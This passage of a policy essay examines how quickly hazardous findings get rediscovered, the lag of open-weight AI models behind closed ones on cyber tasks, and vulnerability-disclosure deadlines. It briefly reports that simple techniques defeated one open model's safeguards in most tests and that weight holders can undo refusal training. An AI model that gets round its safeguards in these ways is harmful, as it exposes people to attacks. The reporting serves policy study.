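All of these rates describe people working before AI models were good at finding flaws. Lang (2026), a member of the software company Red Hat's cryptography team, wrote on a security mailing list in April that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw before the end of its embargo, the period when those who know about a flaw agree to keep it quiet while a patch is prepared. Another member of the list had already argued that any flaw found by a language model should count as public knowledge. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

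A third is far above 12.7 percent, but the comparison is rough because Bagnall gave an impression rather than a count and included minor bugs. Less severe bugs already had more duplicates in 2017, when Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programs, found duplicates for about 17 percent of its most severe flaws and 28 percent of the next tier. By contrast, one participant in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* had reported a dozen or so flaws to a major project and heard of no duplicates.

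AI models don't always find a flaw that someone else has found. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, described Eddie Zhang's test of whether AI could find an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. One automated system missed it after almost twelve hours, and the leading models found it only some of the time. A weaker model found it every time when a simple program made it go through the code file by file.

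A public model that rarely finds a flaw can still make rediscovery likely if many people use it. If the model succeeds in one run out of twenty and a hundred people each run it once on the same code, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is more than 99 percent. A holder can estimate the success rate by giving the problem to public models many times and counting the successes, which is better evidence than any historical average. The test has to use the question an outsider would ask, since a prompt that hints at the answer will make rediscovery look easier than it is.

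In July 2026, two papers proving the same mathematical result were submitted three hours apart, one by Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and the other by Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at the University of California. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that both papers credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. The result concerns unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read later. Earlier methods were either inefficient or depended on unproven assumptions, and the new proofs avoid both problems.

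Ragavan let the model work for two hours at a time and redirected it when necessary, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built at UCLA to propose and criticise solutions. But Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at the same institute earlier that month. Ragavan had also tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years before, so the new tool is the most likely reason for the later success. Ananth told Hall that when someone now mentions an open problem, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it".

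In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis days apart. Computer scientists had relied for about 25 years on this hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26, and Anthropic reported that its own model had found the central algorithm on October 16. The two laboratories used different models, so a shared model can't explain the timing. Both companies' models probably became good enough at about the same time, while the companies were trying them on famous problems. The encryption weaknesses that the two laboratories found separately fit the same explanation.

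Shared tools therefore make rediscovery faster and less independent. Suppose ten groups each have a 30 percent chance of solving a problem this year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 97 percent. If they all rely on the same model, and there is a 30 percent chance that it can solve the problem, the probability is only 30 percent, but all ten succeed together. The share of rivals who lack the finding stays flat for months, then falls suddenly when a better model comes out. The holder can infer very little about the month after such a release from a year without rediscovery before it.

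Real cases fall between these extremes, because people use the same model in different ways. In August PentesterLab described an experiment in which Anthropic had 45 AI agents look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that shared a forum and divided up the work found many flaws that separately assigned agents missed, and the two sets of findings overlapped surprisingly little. Groups are more likely to find different things when there are many flaws to find than when they are all trying to answer one question.

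### Secrets missing from the record

We can measure how long a secret lasted only if we know when it began and when someone else made the same discovery. We know the GCHQ intervals only because the agency disclosed its work in 1997, and the sixteen years for differential cryptanalysis only because Coppersmith wrote about it. A similar secret that a government still holds and nobody has rediscovered would not appear in any list of cases. The longest-lasting secrets are the most likely to be missing, so the known cases make rediscovery look faster than it is.

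Averaging only the secrets that rivals have discovered can greatly underestimate how long secrets last. Suppose a laboratory has five secrets. Rivals discovered three of them after one, two and three years, and the other two are still secret after ten. The three known cases average two years. The right method also counts the time the surviving secrets have lasted, so it divides 26 years of secrecy by three discoveries, which gives nearly nine years. Ablon and Bogart used a method that similarly accounts for surviving secrets, which is a good reason to trust their average life more than a list of famous cases.

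Their allowance works only if nobody else has found the surviving secrets. If foreign agencies had quietly found the other two after four and five years, five discoveries in 15 years would give an average of three years. Hidden rediscovery does happen. Steven Levy's history *Crypto* reports that IBM found differential cryptanalysis independently and that the NSA apparently knew it already, so at least two organisations had it in the 1970s with no public record of either discovery.

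Governments care about whether adversaries have secretly found the same flaws, but there is little direct data on this. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the RAND study by Ablon and Bogart measures how often flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy worry about adversaries who find them and say nothing. Ablon and Bogart wanted data from a rival private group but could not get any, so they used public discoveries as a substitute, which they called a weak assumption. BUSBY had also removed 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share before they received its data. Some rare direct evidence comes from the NSA hacking tools leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak, but five cases are too few to estimate a rate.

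The biases push in opposite directions, and no one knows which is larger. For software, undercounting is probably the bigger problem, since criminals and intelligence agencies search the same programs and don't report what they find.

### Rates a planner could defend

The table shows the chance, calculated from the evidence, that someone else makes the discovery within a year. The half-life is the time until the chance that someone else has made it reaches 50%, assuming a constant rate.

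| Type of finding | Chance within a year | Half-life | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw that a private group uses in an exploit | 6 to 14 percent | 5 to 12 years | Ablon and Bogart, yearly overlap and average life |
| Serious flaw in heavily searched open software | 11 to 22 percent | 3 to 6 years | Herr and colleagues, excluding OpenSSL |
| New idea in cryptography, before AI | 6 to 40 percent | 1 to 11 years | GCHQ and differential cryptanalysis |
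| Flaw within reach of public AI models | 33 to 80 percent | 5 months to 2 years | Bagnall on Samba |

The last row is the least certain. A third of the bugs had a second report, which implies a yearly rediscovery rate of 33 percent if those reports took a full year to arrive, or 80 percent if they took three months and the rate held all year. The cryptography row depends on a handful of cases that are known only because someone rediscovered them.

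For a finding that took unusual skill and that public models fail to reproduce in repeated tests, a planner could defend an estimate of a 5 to 20 percent chance of rediscovery each year. With the illustrative costs used earlier, rediscovery that slow doesn't justify waiting to publish, so the release date has to depend on a repair or some other expected change. If a public model can reproduce the finding, the planner should assume that others will find it within months, or possibly weeks if the question is already public. A finding made with an unreleased model starts in the slower group and can move to the faster one as soon as a comparable model becomes available.

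## How fast AI capabilities spread

A holder who made a finding with an unreleased model needs to estimate when others will have a comparable model. That timing depends on diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developers to others by any route. A careful developer can block some routes but not all.

### Routes out of the laboratory

Publication is the most obvious route, and it includes more than research papers. A company that posts a security fix also shows readers where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. From the fixes alone, the model built working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

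Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. An engineer can't legally take documents, but will remember which experiments failed, so the new employer can avoid repeating them. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole capability at once, without needing the computing power that a stolen training method would require.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may require only a customer account. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This copies abilities without revealing how the first company created them, so a training method can stay secret after its results have spread. In April 2026 the White House argued in a memorandum that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only look comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese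 models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of an earlier Z.ai model as a counterexample.

Independent work takes skilled people, published science and computing power, and computing power is unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, and China about 10 percent.

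Merely knowing that something is possible also helps rivals. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 knew before they started that such a model would work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, but the announcement showed competitors that such a model could be built.

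### Measuring the lag

Researchers can't observe each route by which capabilities spread, but they can measure the combined effect. They measure the lag between the release of a closed model, which people can use only through a service its developer controls, and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with enough computing power can then use the capability privately. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also warns that people who have a model's weights can often easily undo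 its training to refuse harmful requests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before the release of an open model's weights a publicly available closed model first matched its score. The scores come from an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The best open model in early December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

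The research organisation Epoch AI measured cybersecurity capabilities separately in October 2026 and found that open-weight models were 6-7 months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They caution that some scores are based on only a few tests.

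Earlier estimates by the same groups show no steady trend. Epoch AI estimated an average lag on its general index of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for the first five months of 2026. UK AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

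A single release can change the lag a great deal. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a related index, puts the widest gap on record at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 less than a month later, and it was just over four months behind on Raschka's chart. Part of the difference comes from the index, but R1 also copied a new kind of closed model, trained to reason at length before answering. An estimate of the lag made in late December 2024 would have been wrong by several months in January.

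### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated lag between open and closed models depends on what counts as catching up. For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took each day's best open model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better than it. To test significance, Epoch resampled its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the scores. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the resamples. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would have made the lag six months instead of four.

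The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about two months behind. On CAISI's own set, which CAISI fixed before seeing any results and which included unpublished tests, it was about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four months behind in cybersecurity. Other groups measured the same two models:

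| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, general index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated attack on a company network | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall | 8 months | 6 months |

Epoch AI thinks its figures probably understate the gap between open and closed models, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The gap may also depend on the length of the task. UK AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, and open models tended to stall partway through. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence than results on short tasks, because it has few such simulations and a model may stall because it plans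 badly rather than because it can't hack. The gap also varies by field. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories can dominate one area of capability, possibly by training directly on feedback from their users, which a company that gives its weights away may never receive.

All of these figures are averages over many tasks, but a hazardous finding usually depends on one particular skill. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general measure. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it tried to exploit 41 flaws in Chrome and never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The three-month figure would have led people in July to greatly overestimate what open models could do. By mid-September,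 however, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, the model that built the working attacks on Firefox.

A company can also match a model's benchmark score without knowing how that model was trained. Z.ai might equal one of Anthropic's models on a benchmark through quite different training, while Anthropic's technique stays secret. A training method can therefore stay secret for years after another company matches the score. A method can also leak before then, for example when a departing employee reveals it to a company that lacks the computing power to use it. The benchmark lag is a better guide to how long a scientific result produced by a model will stay secret, but someone still has to ask the new model the right question.

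### Falling costs

Once an open model can do something, its price determines how many people can use it. UK AISI compared the cost of pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, cost $15.17 a task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

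The second pair implies a 45-fold fall in five months. That is implausible as a trend, because it would mean a fall of about 9,000-fold in a year. It probably reflects differences in how companies price their models as much as technical progress, and it covers only tasks that were already easy for both. CAISI found a much smaller saving when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was between 53 percent cheaper and 41 percent more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

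Hardware requirements have also fallen quickly. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. If that pattern holds, a capability that only a few companies have today will run on a home computer in about a year, where no provider can monitor it. Lower hardware requirements therefore make it more dangerous to publish a method and less likely that an unpublished one will stay secret.

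### Setting a date from a lag

Suppose a laboratory makes a hazardous finding on January 1, 2027, using a model that it releases the same day. If the laboratory expects open models to repeat the finding after three months, roughly Raschka's figure, it will plan to publish on April 1. If it expects a lag of seven months, the upper end of Epoch's figure for cybersecurity, it will plan for August 1. If it expects twelve months, about the time a capability takes to reach home computers, it will plan for January 1, 2028. If the laboratory keeps the model to itself until May, all three dates should probably move later, because the published lags are measured from a model's public release.

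To see what a wrong guess costs, suppose publishing does 100 units of harm until an open model can repeat the finding, and 10 units after that. Secrecy costs 2 units a month at first. Once open models can repeat the finding it costs 10 a month, because attackers may be using it. These numbers are made up, like those in the earlier examples. The total cost depends on the planned date and on the lag that actually occurs:

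| Planned release | True lag 3 months | True lag 7 months | True lag 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 (month 3) | 16 | 106 | 106 |
| August 1 (month 7) | 56 | 24 | 114 |
| January 1, 2028 (month 12) | 106 | 74 | 34 |

If a wrong guess leads to releasing a finding too early, the release does nearly the full harm and the laboratory has also borne the losses from months of secrecy. The total is higher than the loss of 100 from publishing on day one, so this is worse than no secrecy at all. Waiting too long does less damage at first, but nine months of unnecessary secrecy is as bad as releasing too early. If the three lags are equally likely, the August date is the best of the three, with an average loss of about 65.

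A release condition does much better. If the laboratory publishes as soon as an open model can repeat the finding, the cost is 16, 24 or 34, an average of about 25. The laboratory can check for this by giving each new open model the problem many times. If it tests once a month, it will publish about two weeks late on average, which adds 5 to the cost. The tests have to be frequent because abilities can appear suddenly. In July 2026, open models could not carry out the most serious attacks on Chrome, but by September one could attack Firefox. A laboratory testing every six months might have missed the change until the new year.

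Tests of open models won't detect a foreign government that secretly reproduces the finding, so a holder worried about that should also set a latest release date. The lag estimates can help the holder choose when to start testing and what that latest date should be, but they are much less useful for choosing the actual release date.

### Whether tight security would lengthen the lag

All the recorded lags come from an industry with weak secrecy. Companies sell access to their best models, so rivals can distil them. Companies also announce what their models can do, and their engineers change employers. If capabilities spread quickly only because of these conditions, we can't use past lags to predict how fast a finding would spread under the kind of security governments use for weapons research.

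Blocking leaks, theft and distillation would slow the spread of a capability, but how much depends on their share of the total rate, which is the sum of the rates of the separate routes. Suppose a capability spreads at a combined rate of two a year, which means it takes six months on average. Blocking all three would stretch the average to two years if they account for three quarters of that rate, but only to eight months if they account for a quarter. None of the lag estimates separates the routes, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

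The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the nearest thing to a test of time-limited secrecy. From April 2026, Anthropic limited access to selected defenders. By June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the restriction no longer mattered because open models had caught up. That was premature, given Kimi K3's results in July. But Fasano and colleagues concluded in September that open models with similar strengths had arrived, about five months after the announcement and well within the usual range of delays. In the meantime, the defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The case is weak evidence about real secrecy, however, because Anthropic had announced what the model could do, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as strong in cybersecurity, in the same month.

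Independent work probably accounts for a large share of the spread of capabilities among the leading companies. For example, when Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the encryption weaknesses, neither could have distilled the other's unreleased model, though hints may have passed through shared contacts. Smaller developers may depend more on distillation, so tighter controls on access would slow them more.

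The more important reply to this objection is that a laboratory can protect its own finding but cannot stop general models elsewhere from improving and spreading until others can use them to repeat the result. For a flaw in software or a result in mathematics, the industry's ordinary lag therefore applies, however well the laboratory guards its files. The objection is stronger for training methods, because rivals can rediscover them only through large and expensive experiments, and a better public chatbot may be little help. It would also be stronger if governments made every leading company tighten its security at once. Capabilities would then spread more slowly than the recorded lags suggest, and a laboratory that had promised to publish after seven months would probably release its finding too early.

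## Deadlines set by the time a repair takes

A laboratory that times publication by the spread of AI capabilities has to predict what its rivals will do. Computer security researchers usually time publication by how long a software maker needs to repair a flaw, which is easier to predict. They call this practice coordinated disclosure and have used it for thousands of flaws.

### From private report to publication

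The finder of a flaw first describes it privately to the vendor (the company or group of volunteers that maintains the software) and gives the date she will publish it. The vendor confirms the problem, writes a patch and sends it to users. The finder then publishes the details, which lets other people check the patch and look for similar mistakes elsewhere.

If the vendor ignores the researcher, she can ask for help from a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report and contact the vendor. They start planning publication 45 days after they first try to make contact, so a vendor can't delay this by not replying.

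CERT/CC (2000) announced the 45-day limit in October 2000, and it still applies whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* addresses the objection that it would be safer to keep a flaw secret until there is a fix. In CERT/CC's experience, researchers who see no prospect of orderly publication often publish on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

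Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose a 90-day deadline after Google had tried a release condition. Under that condition, a flaw was published when the vendor had fixed it. According to Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers had left the timing to vendors for more than a decade, on the theory that publishing before a repair endangers users. This gave vendors little reason to hurry. Many repairs took over six months, and some never came.

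The team adjusted the rule several times. From 2015 it allowed 14 extra days to a vendor that was about to deliver a patch. In 2021 it began waiting 30 days after a patch before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch (Willis, 2021). In a later trial, it also started naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report (Willis, 2025). This carried little risk, because all complex software has flaws and attackers learn almost nothing from hearing that someone has found another.

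In November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced most of this with a single rule. Project Zero now publishes a vulnerability's details 90 days after reporting it, patched or not. The period drops to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Under the old rules, a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113 (Project Zero, *90+30 policy*). Publication would now come on day 90, a week after the patch.

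### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws subject to its deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the 14-day grace period. The remaining 60, or 3 percent, became public without a patch.

These figures suggest that vendors time their patches to the deadline. After 90 days, 298 flaws were still unpatched. At the rate of the first 90 days, vendors would have patched about 75 of these in the next two weeks. They patched more than three times that many, although monthly update schedules may explain part of the difference.

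The team also reports that one vendor responded 40 percent faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team gives no comparison group, so both vendors might have improved anyway. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines, so part of the gain may come from delaying other repairs.

Better evidence comes from a 2010 statistical study by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang. They used records of flaws from the early 2000s, held by CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the flaws became public. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. At a constant rate, that would cut an average wait of 100 days to about 40. The study measures the effect of publication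 itself, so it is weaker evidence of how vendors behave as a deadline approaches, but it supports the idea that they respond to the threat of publication.

A short fixed deadline suits software because the vendor can almost always fix the flaw itself, and the threat of publication pushes it to do so. Project Zero thinks little harm results when a vendor misses the date, because its reports usually cover only one of the several flaws an attacker needs. Anyone able to build the rest of the attack could probably have found a similar flaw without help.

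### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 put this system under strain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations also received access. They were to search their own software for flaws before Anthropic's rivals released similar models. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

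Anthropic at first restricted what partners could tell outsiders. It then allowed them to share findings with other companies, government agencies, software maintainers and the public (Computing, *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*). In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Repairs were much slower than discovery. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, but only 75 had a patch. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only completed repairs, it leaves out the flaws that were taking longest. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

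According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2. Fewer than one in seven had reached maintainers, mainly because people have to check the candidates first. Of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported, 629 (about one in eight) had a patch. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives only 217 fixes, the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's list of individual findings.

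Neither count covers the whole programme, because both leave out the patches that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). Mozilla, which has paid staff, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

Volunteers maintain much of the rest. If one of them can repair a serious flaw every two weeks and receives ten reports on the same day, the last repair is finished after 140 days. Six of the ten repairs would be finished within a 90-day deadline, and two within a 30-day deadline. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) describes how the security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped all work from September 17 to October 6 to rest. The team still published a record number of flaws that September.

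This would seem to call for longer deadlines, but the people who set them have shortened them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, citing faster rediscovery by AI models.

| Who and when | Report to publication | Extra wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, since 2000 | 45 days | None |
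| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, since November 13, 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | None |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports from January 1, 2027 | 30 or 45 days | 30 days |

The two newest policies differ on whether to withhold a flaw's details after a patch appears. Project Zero's Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI models can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic still waits 30 days before publishing them. Project Zero is probably right about skilled attackers, given that GLM-5.3 built attacks from Firefox's published fixes. Anthropic's wait may still stop people who would copy a ready-made explanation but would not analyse a patch.

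Vendors told Project Zero that if it shortened its deadline suddenly, they might rush to fix the bugs it reported before more severe ones reported by others, or decide that they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. The team therefore spread the change over more than a year.

A bigger worry is that shorter deadlines don't create more people to write patches. Project Zero argued that unpatched disclosures do little harm because they are rare and hard to use. But if seven in eight of Anthropic's reports were still unpatched when their deadlines expired, publication would reveal thousands of flaws. AI models also now do much of the work of turning a flaw into an attack. Some companies are trying to add repair capacity instead. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, set up a shared response team called Akrites in June to help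 critical open-source projects.

In November, Anthropic said that some serious flaws had passed its own 90-day limit without publication, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days. The extension may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but a deadline puts little pressure on anyone if its holder can quietly let it pass. Project Zero's deadline is credible because the team had published 95 unpatched flaws by July 2025.

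After a patch is published, users still have to install it. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Officials Consider Three-Day Patch Rule in Wake of Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that in May officials were considering giving US government agencies three days, instead of two weeks, to fix flaws that attackers were already using.

### The bird flu papers

In biology there is often no vendor to notify. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each submitted a paper on whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the methods and other details that might help someone repeat the work. The board could only advise, but both journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give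 the full versions to scientists who needed them.

Nobody found a workable system for sharing the details selectively. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay, partly because no such system could be ready soon. On March 30 the board reversed its position, voting unanimously in favour of publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

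The delay lasted four to six months. It produced clearer manuscripts and a new US policy on overseeing such research, issued the day before the vote, but no vaccine or other defence that would have made the details less dangerous. If the board had set a 90-day deadline in December, the papers would have come out in mid-March, before the board had reconsidered and with the world no better protected. The case for publishing rested on a new judgement of the benefits and risks, which a review date could have prompted just as well.

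Scientists who worked on the virus had also agreed in January to stop certain experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. With no repair to wait for, they had no obvious point to end it, and each argument for stopping at day 60 applied equally at day 120.

Later reviews have also had problems. According to the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, US oversight of risky biology has been so slow and opaque that few projects go through it.

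### When a repair can set the date

A holder can base a release date on repair time if a fix exists, someone is able and obliged to carry it out, and outsiders can tell when it is complete.

| Finding | Is there a fix? | Who owns it? | Can outsiders see completion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a web browser | Yes, often within weeks | The browser's maker | The patch, yes; installation, partly |
| Flaw in a volunteer project | Yes | Volunteers, often overloaded | The patch, yes; installation, rarely |
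| Flaw in a processor's design | Often only partial | Several chip and software makers | Partly |
| Weakness in an encryption standard | Yes, by replacing it | Everyone who uses it | With difficulty |
| The H5N1 papers | No quick one | Nobody | There is nothing to observe |

The usual partial answer to a slow repair is a longer deadline. Project Zero gave the makers of processors and operating systems 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the way most modern processors work. That was one of only ten extensions in about 2,100 cases. Anthropic likewise negotiates the disclosure date if a flaw affects critical infrastructure or requires a change to a standard. The move to new encryption standards will take years.

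Even for software, it can be hard to tell when a repair is complete. Project Zero often exchanged several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, and this became unmanageable with several new flaws a week. The team still tracks repairs, but they no longer affect the disclosure date. A release condition is better than a fixed date only if the condition is easy to check, and with thousands of findings it may not be.

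Assigning responsibility for a repair is the part that governments can most easily do. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose adapting the procedure for disclosing software vulnerabilities to dangerous abilities in AI models. Developers would report these abilities to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to agencies assigned to respond before the public learned of the abilities. O'Brien and colleagues note that no one is clearly responsible for some risks, such as models that deceive people or act without supervision.

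When nobody is responsible for acting on a warning, it can produce little more than agreement. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, but according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, the letter contained no commitments or deadlines.

However, naming an agency doesn't create a fix. In O'Brien and colleagues' example, a biological design tool becomes much better at designing pathogens, and governments track the tool's progress and develop countermeasures gradually. The agency in charge could set a date to review the secrecy, but without a repair time it couldn't calculate a release date.

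## The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in 2026

Replacing a weak encryption standard takes years because everyone who uses it has to switch. In 2026, researchers at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI found better ways to attack such standards, and each company had to decide how much to publish before users could finish switching.

### What public-key encryption protects

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank have to agree on a secret key over a network that strangers can read. Public-key encryption makes this possible. The bank has a public key, which anyone can see, and a matching private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Similar mathematics lets the bank sign messages, so the browser can check that it isn't talking to an impostor. Software makers also use it to sign their updates.

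Most of this relies on two older families of methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. RSA is secure only if nobody can quickly find two large prime numbers from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on the difficulty of working out how many times a point on a curve was added to itself. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, but nobody has built one that large.

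Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but replaces these problems with ones that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but seems to be extremely hard in hundreds.

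### Google's hidden circuits

The first of the year's withheld results concerned quantum computers. In March, Babbush and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that breaking the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin would take two to three times fewer qubits (units of quantum information) and operations than a 2023 estimate had suggested. The Google-led team published its estimate but withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations that achieve it. Google Research explained in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that it had consulted the US government and wanted others to be able to check the claim without getting "a roadmap for bad actors".

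It did this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks you which happened. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince your friend that the balls differ, without revealing which is red.

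Google's version needs no back-and-forth between the prover and the checker. Its researchers wrote a program that tests whether a circuit correctly adds two points on the curve and counts its qubits and operations. A full attack repeats this addition step. They ran the program privately on their own circuit, inside software that produces a short certificate of the result. Anyone can check the certificate and learn that Google has a circuit that does this step with 1,175 error-protected qubits and about 2.6 million resource-intensive operations called Toffoli gates.

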